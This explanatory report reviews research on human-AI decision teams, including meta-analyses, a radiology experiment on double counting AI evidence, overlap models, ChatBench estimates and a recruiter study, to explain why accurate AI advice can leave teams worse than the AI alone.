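# How accurate AI advice can still make human-AI teams perform worse

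## What it means for a human-AI team to perform worse

In a 2023 experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they could see an AI system's verdict on each review. The AI system alone was right 73% of the time.

These people did better with the system's help, but the system would have done better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites this experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and two colleagues as an example of a pattern that recurs in research on people who decide with a machine's advice. Such advice is now common. Software marks suspicious spots on a scan before a radiologist reads it, and judges see risk scores when they set bail. In this report, an *adviser* is any system that gives a person a prediction, an alert or a recommendation, from a simple rule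 to a large language model. A *human-AI team* is a person who makes the decision after seeing an adviser's output, and the *unaided baseline* is how well the same people do on the same cases without the adviser.

An adviser that is right most of the time usually helps, but researchers have found accurate advisers that made people's decisions worse, and others that did not benefit the patients concerned. Telling these cases apart requires terms, first for how good the adviser is and then for what the team is compared with.

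### How to score an adviser

Suppose an adviser looks at the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and gives each patient a probability of having it. With invented counts, the result might look like this:

| Probability the adviser gives | Patients | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

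Someone must choose a threshold to turn these probabilities into alerts. Suppose the hospital flags only the top row. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that are flagged, here 50 of 100, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that are not flagged, here 850 of 900, or 94%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 50 of 100, or 50%. If the hospital also flags the middle row, sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 54% and positive predictive value to 18%, even though the adviser hasn't changed.

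Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If the adviser with the stricter threshold is used in a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 5 ill patients and 55 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value falls from 50% to about 8%. An adviser with respectable test results can therefore produce mostly false alarms where the disease is rare.

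An adviser is well *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events it gives a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time. The invented adviser is perfectly calibrated because half the patients in the 50% row are ill, as are a tenth of those in the 10% row, and so on.

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measures how well the adviser ranks patients. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the disease who are flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient with the disease has the higher score in 62,100 pairs and ties in 21,800, so the AUC is (62,100 + 10,900) / 90,000,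 or 0.81. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

An adviser can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If every probability in the table were halved, the AUC would still be 0.81, but every risk would be half what it should be. If all 1,000 patients were given a probability of 10%, calibration would be perfect, but the AUC would be 0.5 and the adviser would be useless for choosing whom to treat. Plain accuracy, the share of correct calls, is the least informative measure when a disease is rare. With the strict threshold, the adviser is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients, the same number as a rule that never flags anybody.

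### Accurate advice, better decisions, better outcomes

All of these measures describe the adviser on its own, and researchers can compute them from old records with known answers. To find out whether people decide better with the adviser, researchers need an experiment in which people decide with and without it. Showing whether anyone is better off as a result usually takes a trial that follows patients for weeks or years.

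People often assume that an accurate AI model will improve its users' decisions and the outcomes that follow. Sánchez (2026) warns in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that a model's accuracy doesn't prove that the doctors who consult it think any better. Researchers have done a fair amount of work on whether AI improves its users' decisions. A 2025 review of cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 82% on their own, compared with 79% and 87% with AI, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. These figures measure how accurately clinicians read the images and don't show whether any patient lived longer.

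Accurate advice can fail to improve people's decisions, or can improve them without improving outcomes. In one large experiment, radiologists who saw accurate AI predictions diagnosed no better on average. In a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, correct alerts brought patients no overall benefit.

### Three baselines

Whether a human-AI team performs worse depends on whether it is compared with the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. *Impairment* means the team does worse than the person alone. A *shortfall against the AI* means it does better than the person but worse than the AI, as with the hotel reviews. *Complementarity* means it beats both. Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy" and any improvement on the person alone "augmentation".

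The experiments they collected contain all three:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Shortfall against the AI |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Complementarity |
| Summarising posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | Impairment |

The first two rows come from the same researchers, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy for both tasks. The tasks differed in their material and in how well people could judge it. Knowing the AI's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether a team will outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In the third row, people could edit an AI-drafted summary, and the result was slightly worse than what people produced alone.

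The right baseline depends on the alternatives. If law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, the AI can't be used alone, so the useful comparison is with the person alone. If either could do the job, an organisation that uses a team with 69% accuracy instead of an AI with 73% gives up some accuracy. But only the comparison with the person alone can show whether the AI's advice made people's decisions worse, and in the hotel-review study it did not.

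### What 106 experiments found

The fullest evidence on all three baselines comes from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. Those 74 described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

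Each result was converted to Hedges' *g* so that, say, a percentage of correct diagnoses could be compared with an error in predicted house prices. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of 2 percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

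On average, the teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07), but considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). This is the same pattern as in the hotel-review result.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone explains most of this. In 249 of the 370 comparisons the AI was better, and the teams did well below its level (*g* = -0.54). In the other 121 the person was better, and the teams beat both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation also fits. In over 95% of these systems a person made the final decision, so the team's score starts from the person's own ability and rises by whatever the advice adds. The supplement to the preprint,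 *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), supports this explanation, since it shows that teams improved on the person alone in both groups, by 0.74 where the AI was better and by 0.40 where the person was. Any improvement counts as complementarity when the person is already better than the AI, but even a large improvement leaves a shortfall when the AI is far ahead.

Accounts of the finding often leave out what the teams were compared with. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article for managers, Malone says that people would have expected the combination to be better, "but it was statistically significantly worse". The press release from MIT Sloan (2024) said that combining humans and AI for decisions "often fell short". Even the published paper's discussion section says the teams performed "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", which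 a reader could easily take to mean worse than both. On average, the teams outperformed the weaker of the two by *g* = 1.14, a very large margin. In a headline about this research, "Teams do worse" usually means worse than the AI would have done without the person. That is a reason to ask what the person contributes, but it isn't evidence that the AI's advice made anyone's decisions worse.

The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options or gave a number, teams performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = -0.27). In creation tasks, where participants wrote or made something open-ended, teams performed better (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. The gain therefore only weakly supports the common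 claim that people and AI work well together on creative tasks.

These averages are a poor guide to how a particular team will perform, because results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better party to something other than sampling error. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team scored higher than the better party in 44% of comparisons. The average advantage of teams over people alone is also probably somewhat overstated, because tests in the preprint found signs that studies reporting an improvement were more likely to be published. The tests found no such signs for the comparison with the better party.

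### Old systems, short experiments and no feedback

The search ended in June 2023, so the dataset contains hardly any of the language models that most people now mean by AI. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the experimenters simulated the AI instead of using a working system. The settings were also artificial. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) coded the design of each experiment in all 74 papers. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online studies, and 332 came from studies with a single session, according to their supplement. The median participant judged 30 cases. No participant had worked with the adviser for a year, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

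Berger and colleagues, who first posted their reanalysis in December 2025, were most interested in the lack of feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer as they went along. Without feedback, a person has little way to learn when the adviser is reliable. Teams tended to do worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone in studies without feedback (*g* = -0.17) and slightly better in studies with it (*g* = 0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, teams without feedback did clearly worse than the better party (*g* = -0.31), while teams with feedback did better (*g* = 0.30, though again with an interval that includes zero). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

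This is suggestive, and it would explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations on their own did not help. But the evidence for the favourable combination comes from 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that studies that give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback is also easier to give in a laboratory than in a clinic, where the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

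### Newer studies of generative AI

There is now better evidence on the question of older systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers, screen them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. The teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = -0.35, with an interval from -0.52 to -0.18).

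In the first dataset, the results by year of publication rose from -0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which might have meant that researchers were learning to build better teams. The newer studies in the second dataset do not continue this rise. Because the two datasets differ in their tasks and systems, the comparison does not show that teams have got worse, only that more capable AI has not by itself produced complementarity. Similarly, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinicians working with language models, found that the clinician with the model did not consistently beat the model alone.

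*AutoAnalysis* has weaknesses of its own. The human checks on the AI agents' work were small, and the authors did them themselves. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results are missing. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone. For the rest, it is unclear whether the team achieved complementarity or did better than the person but worse than the AI. Such measurements are more common in medicine, but still not common enough. In the 2026 scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone.

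### Losses inside an average gain

Average performance can also hide the errors that matter most. One referee, whose report appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, raised this objection to the first version of the 2024 meta-analysis. The referee argued that people keep a human in charge of bail decisions or radiology because they fear rare, serious mistakes, which a comparison of average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by their severity. Their pooled results still rely on the original experiments' scoring, and many of those experiments used a single measure of overall accuracy.

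A person may catch an adviser's rare errors or may adopt them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined this question by question, reanalysing an experiment in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's answer and explanation. On average, the teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but the gains came almost entirely from questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. In a second dataset, where people could converse with a language model, Riedl and Weidmann found gains even on questions the model could not solve by itself, so the pattern may have more to do with one-way advice than with AI in general. The models in that second dataset, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B,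 are now old.

One-way advice can make the same people more or less accurate, depending on how often the adviser errs. Suppose advice raises people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on the cases the adviser gets right and lowers it by 30 points on the cases it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy stays the same if the adviser is right 75% of the time. An adviser that is right 70% of the time would make these people less accurate, even if they were right only 60% of the time without it.

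## How accurate extra information can lead to worse judgements

Decision theorists have a formal argument that advice from a usually accurate adviser can't make people's decisions worse, because people who find the advice unhelpful can ignore it and decide as they would have done anyway. The argument is valid, so if accurate advice lowers people's accuracy in an experiment, one of the argument's premises must be false in that experiment.

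### The argument that information cannot hurt

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient based on some evidence, and then also receives an AI's prediction. Every decision rule the doctor could have used before is still available, because the doctor can ignore the prediction. The best rule with the prediction therefore can't cause more harm from wrong decisions, on average, than the best rule without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call the difference in average harm the marginal value of the AI's information, which is always zero or positive. This holds only on average, since even a good prediction will sometimes mislead a perfect reasoner.

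The argument assumes that the doctor wants the same result as whoever measures the accuracy. It also assumes that the doctor's own evidence stays the same, which is false if doctors look less carefully at a scan once software has checked it. Most importantly, it assumes that the doctor updates correctly, using Bayes' rule to revise a probability given new evidence. To do this, the doctor needs to know both how accurate the AI is and how much of its evidence the doctor doesn't already have.

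In the research below, the assumption that people update correctly on new information fails. Being free to ignore advice only protects people if they know when to ignore it. In Amin and colleagues' framework, the benefit of advice is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly, so the team does worse than the person alone whenever the penalty is larger. Even a very accurate AI can have a small marginal value if the doctor already knows most of the information it provides, and a modest mistake in using its advice is then enough to make the team do worse than the doctor alone.

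### 227 radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professional radiologists update their judgements correctly. The 227 participants read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

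The radiologists saw X-rays in four conditions: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The clinical history included information such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and had no access to clinical histories.

Radiologists are expensive and differ a lot in skill, so each worked in more than one condition. One group of 159 each assessed 60 patients, a different 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier predictions. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Before starting, participants saw 50 examples of the AI's output, learned how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, and had to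 answer comprehension questions correctly.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 on these findings and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not.

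The radiologists still did no better on average when they saw the AI's predictions. With the X-ray alone, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the right answer (1 if the condition was present, 0 if not) was 0.226. Showing the AI's prediction widened the gap by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the effect wasn't detectable. Showing the clinical history narrowed it by 0.009, or about 4%. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, since their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them.

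The average effect combines gains and losses. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better than those who did not when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, meaning the condition was probably absent. They did worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Very high probabilities were too rare to support a firm conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the predictions improved radiologists' assessments in cases where they had been unsure without the AI, but worsened them where they had been confident that a condition was absent.

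The link between the radiologists' own confidence and the AI's effect may be partly an artefact. Radiologists don't give exactly the same probability each time they read an X-ray. If a radiologist's first answer was unusually low, the next is likely to be higher with or without an AI, and when the condition is absent, that increase looks like harm caused by the AI. The link with the AI's confidence doesn't have this problem, because the AI's probability for a case is fixed. That link alone shows that the radiologists did not update correctly, since they could have ignored every middling prediction and done as well on those cases as they did without the AI.

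### Why underweighting is harmless and double counting is not

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of belief updating that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. It works with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then puts a weight on each term:

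log odds after the advice = b × (log of the strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before the advice)

Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. *Automation neglect* means giving an automated adviser less weight than its evidence deserves, which in this model is b < d. *Automation bias* means giving it more weight than its evidence deserves, or b > d.

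Suppose a doctor treats whenever the probability of disease is above 50%, and currently estimates it at 20%. The AI supplies new evidence that is eight times as likely if the disease is present. The correct odds are now 2 to 1, or 67%, so the doctor should treat. A doctor who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only about 2.8 (the square root of 8), arrives at 41% and doesn't treat, which is the same decision as without the AI. Any evidence strong enough to change this doctor's decision at half weight would also change it at full weight. Automation neglect alone therefore causes missed improvements but no harm. Automation bias can cause harm, because the doctor may change a decision based on evidence that is too weak to justify it.

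Double counting instead depends on *overlap*, the share of the adviser's evidence that the person already holds. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. A radiologist who notices the shadow should go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. An AI that has detected the same shadow and nothing else will also give 31%. Its prediction is accurate and perfectly calibrated, but it adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 31%. A radiologist who treats it as a second, independent opinion multiplies by four again and reaches 64%. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, double counting the accurate prediction leads the radiologist to recommend treatment that the evidence doesn't justify.

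People who double count can even adjust their judgements in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the condition being assessed was present about 15% of the time, so an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence of disease on its own. For a radiologist who has already studied the same X-ray, it may be evidence against disease, because a clear abnormality would have led to a higher number. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although correct updating would have lowered their estimates.

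Agarwal and colleagues compared versions of the model with and without double counting. In the version that fitted best, radiologists made both errors, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own and giving it a weight of only 0.26, against 0.88 for their own opinion. Only this version reproduced the losses when the AI was uncertain. The researchers also identified the 22.5% of assessments in which a radiologist who double counted would move in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 in these assessments and reduced it by 0.095 in the 25.1% where their theory predicted a benefit.

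The model predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. It predicted a benefit of only 0.018 where the radiologists gained 0.095. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Their proof that automation neglect is harmless also requires d to be exactly 1. They estimated d at 0.88, so some of the harm could come from radiologists giving too little weight to their own opinion once they had seen the AI's.

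Double counting and underweighting the AI partly cancel out. In the example of the shadow, a radiologist who double counts but gives the AI a weight of 0.26 arrives at 39% instead of 64%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about overlap, would remove this offset. Because radiologists make both errors, Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to the two together.

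People can underuse AI for different reasons. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology study, about a related experiment with fact-checkers. Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers underused an AI, but mainly because they overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged theirs about right and underrated the AI. Moehring added that both studies concern systems that classify cases, and that there is no comparable standard of correct use against which to measure people using generative AI.

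### What counted as the right answer

Many conditions that show up on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it only for some patients. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to assess every case. A condition counted as present if the average of their five probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel, so if the AI found something that all five experts missed, that counted as the AI's mistake.

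The headline figures depend on this choice of standard. When the standard was instead built from the unaided readings of the other participants, the AI fell from the 78th percentile of radiologists to between the 43rd and the 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen clinical histories. Seeing its predictions then made radiologists slightly worse on average, by 0.008 or 0.019. When the standard was the experts' average probability, without the 50% cut-off, the predictions made radiologists slightly better, by 0.006. A standard made from unaided readings probably favours unaided radiologists, so the expert panel is the fairer standard. But "no average gain" is a safer summary of the experiment than "better than 78%". The finding that the predictions made radiologists worse when the AI was uncertain is better supported, since the paper reports it under all the alternative standards.

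### A model with overlap built in

In the radiology experiment, the AI and the amount of overlap were fixed. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which both can vary, along with how the person uses the advice. Amin and all the colleagues who developed the framework also worked on this paper.

The model uses a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Evidence comes in small pieces called cues. Each cue points towards the right answer on average, but with random noise that is independent of the noise in other cues. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share some. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's cues that the person also has. If λ = 0.5, half the AI's evidence is new to the person.

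Each side adds up its cues to get its log odds for "yes". How informative this total is depends on the side's capability, τ, which is the number of cues multiplied by how informative each one is. The total has an average of τ in the direction of the right answer and a variance of 2τ, so the ratio of its average to its standard deviation is √(τ/2). The chance of being right is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. A person with τ_H = 2 has a ratio of 1 and is right 84.1% of the time.

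When the AI's advice arrives, the person multiplies their own total by a weight w_H and the AI's total by a weight w_A, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The team's accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ))

The numerator is the average size of the combined signal, and the denominator is its noise. The last term in the denominator is the noise added by overlap between the human's and the AI's cues. Noise in a cue that only one of them has enters the sum once, but noise in a shared cue enters twice and doesn't average out.

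The amount of overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's can matter as much as the AI's accuracy. If each is right 84.1% of the time and their judgements get equal weight, the team is right 92.1% of the time when they share no evidence, 87.6% when they share half, and 84.1% when they share all of it. Equal weights are correct for equally capable partners, so the team's accuracy falls only because the AI has less to add. In the interview with Krass, Moehring concludes that developers might train an AI on what people tend to miss, even if the result is not the most accurate AI on its own.

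### When a better AI makes the team worse

A person who double counts treats the two totals as independent. In the model, this means w_H = 1 and a w_A that doesn't change with the overlap. Suppose the person has τ_H = 2, gives both totals a weight of 1, and already has every cue that the AI has (λ = 1). The right response is to ignore the AI and stay at 84.1%. The formula gives the following results:

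| AI's capability (τ_A) | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Raising the AI's capability from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the AI ten percentage points more accurate but the team slightly less accurate. At 0.5, the AI has a quarter of the person's cues. The person counts those cues twice and the rest once, which gives the shared cues too much influence on the answer. Improving the AI at first makes the person count more cues twice. By the last row, the person counts every cue twice, so the cues regain their correct relative weights and the loss disappears.

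With equal weights, double counting lowers accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points in this model, however able the person is. Larger losses occur only if the person also overweights the AI. If the person in the example gave the AI's total a weight of 3, an AI with a capability of 0.4 would lower the team's accuracy to 78.8%. A large drop in a real team's accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from double counting alone.

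Kong and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which double counting impairs judgement. When people give their own evidence a weight of w_H = 1 and the AI's evidence a weight of w_A, the overlap λ must be greater than 1 − w_A/2, and the AI's capability must be less than τ_H × (w_A + 2λ − 2)/w_A, where τ_H is the person's capability. At equal weights, the person must already have more than half of the AI's evidence, and the AI must be weaker than the person. Distrusting the AI raises the overlap needed for harm, to about 86% at w_A = 0.285.

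Distrust reduces the team's accuracy more when the AI is strong. If the same person works with an AI that has a capability of 8, an overlap of only 0.2, and a weight of 0.285, the team is right 94.6% of the time. That is far better than the person's 84.1%, but worse than the 97.7% the AI achieves alone. Correct weights, about 0.24 for the person's evidence and 0.95 for the AI's, would have brought the team to 97.8%, just above the AI.

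As an AI gets stronger, the team tends to stop doing worse than the person alone and start doing worse than the AI alone. If people's habits stay the same, a sufficiently capable AI helps them even when they use its advice badly, but their own noisier evidence then drags the team's result below the AI's. How soon this happens depends on how much people trust the AI, so a level of trust that avoids one problem can bring on the other. With an overlap of 0.2, the AI overtakes the team once it is right about 90% of the time if people give it a weight of 0.285, and about 96% of the time if they give it a weight of 1.

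### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset that Serina Chang and two colleagues published in 2025. Its 643 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates use 2,199 pairs of answers from the 315 participants who first answered alone and then received a definite recommendation from the AI.

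| AI | AI alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | Shortfall against the AI |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 79.5% | No clear difference |

Across both groups, people were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI. They responded to the two AIs in much the same way, and the difference in the AIs' accuracy explains about 93% of the difference in how much people improved. This fits the prediction that a stronger AI produces a shortfall if people don't change how they respond to it.

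Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of its proper weight, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.246 to 0.322. A second method gave 0.254. These figures are close to the radiologists' 0.26, but this may be a coincidence, because the researchers measured the AI's evidence differently. In ChatBench, they based its strength on how often the AI answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one conversation and couldn't know that number. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore be ignorance of how reliable the AI was on a given question.

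A simulation by the same researchers suggests that more trust in the AI would help people working with GPT-4o but not those working with Llama. Whenever a person and the AI disagreed, a rule chose the final answer in the person's place. It picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues' explanation is that people could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule could not do.

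ChatBench provides much less evidence on double counting. The researchers' preferred method puts the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while their other method puts it at 0.48 and 0.37, reversing which model has the greater overlap. Estimates of how much people adjusted for the overlap range from about a third of the correct amount to all of it. All of these overlap figures are well below the 0.86 at which the model predicts harm for people who trust the AI this little, so the experiment did not test the conditions under which double counting should make people's judgements worse. Evidence that it does so still comes mainly from the radiologists, who looked at the same image as their adviser.

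## Less effort and fading skill in the people advised

The models in the previous section treat the person's own evidence as fixed. At work, people choose how carefully to read a scan or a résumé, and accurate AI advice gives them less reason to be careful. If they read less carefully for long enough, they may also become less skilled at it.

### How good advice lowers the return on looking

*Crowding out* happens when people stop looking for evidence because the adviser has already given them a good answer, so the team loses any evidence that only they would have found. In the model from the previous section, suppose a person and an AI are each right 84.1% of the time and share no evidence. Without the AI, studying a case raises the person's accuracy from 50%, by guessing, to 84.1%, a gain of 34 percentage points. If the person has already seen the AI's answer, the same work raises the team's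 accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%, a gain of only 8 points. Someone with forty more cases to get through may decide that 8 points aren't worth the work.

Crowding out differs from automation bias, in which people give the AI's answer too much weight. People who follow the AI without studying the case themselves may be giving its answer the right weight, since they have no other information. Crowding out can also do harm when the advice is accurate. For example, an AI might give a well-calibrated estimate that a patient has a 40% chance of having a disease, when a doctor who also read the patient's notes could have raised the figure to 90% or lowered it to 5%.

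### A model in which a better AI is a worse partner

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works out what this trade-off does to a team's accuracy. The model concerns a recruiter deciding whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. An AI gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the density a × s^(a − 1), and bad candidates' scores have the density a × (1 − s)^(a − 1), where a is the AI's precision. When a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate and the AI is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0. If half the candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives these odds that a candidate with score s is good:

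odds = (s / (1 − s))^(a − 1)

In the model, the recruiter can either follow the AI with no effort or spend effort C on an investigation that always reveals the truth. If a right decision is worth 1, investigating is worth 1 − C, so the recruiter investigates only when the chance that the AI is wrong about a candidate is greater than C.

Suppose C = 0.2. The AI alone is then right 1 − (1/2)^a of the time. The recruiter investigates candidates with scores between 1 − t and t, where (t / (1 − t))^(a − 1) = 4, and the team is wrong about a share (1 − t)^a of all candidates. That gives the following results:

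| AI alone | Candidates investigated | Team | Recruiter's payoff (accuracy minus cost of effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 89% | 98.5% | 0.81 |
| 80% | 45% | 95.6% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 20% | 96.8% | 0.93 |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% | 0.96 |

Improving the AI from 65% to 80% accuracy lowers the team's accuracy by about three points, because the recruiter investigates half as many candidates. Further improvements raise the team's accuracy again, because the AI's advice needs less checking. The recruiter gains from every improvement, as the last column shows, and is behaving rationally. An employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't do the investigating is worse off when accuracy falls. In this model, recruiters who underrate the AI make better decisions because they investigate more.

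Dell'Acqua assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would exist if effort only improved a person's accuracy. But the size of the loss depends heavily on this assumption. When careful people are often wrong, an employer loses less if they stop being careful, and loses nothing if the AI already has all the evidence they would have found.

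### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, who received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew their mathematical ability.

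Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, learning after each decision whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32, for which they got no feedback. Chance determined whether a recruiter had no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that simply reported the true answer. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. After excluding 19 who failed an attention check, Dell’Acqua found the following:

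| Adviser | Agreed with the AI | Right decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The score out of 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it, so a correct decision scores higher when the recruiter is more confident.

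The best-known finding is that recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. Their decisions differed by one percentage point, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The difference in the score out of 10 is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The finding therefore rests much more on how confident the recruiters were than on whom they chose to interview.

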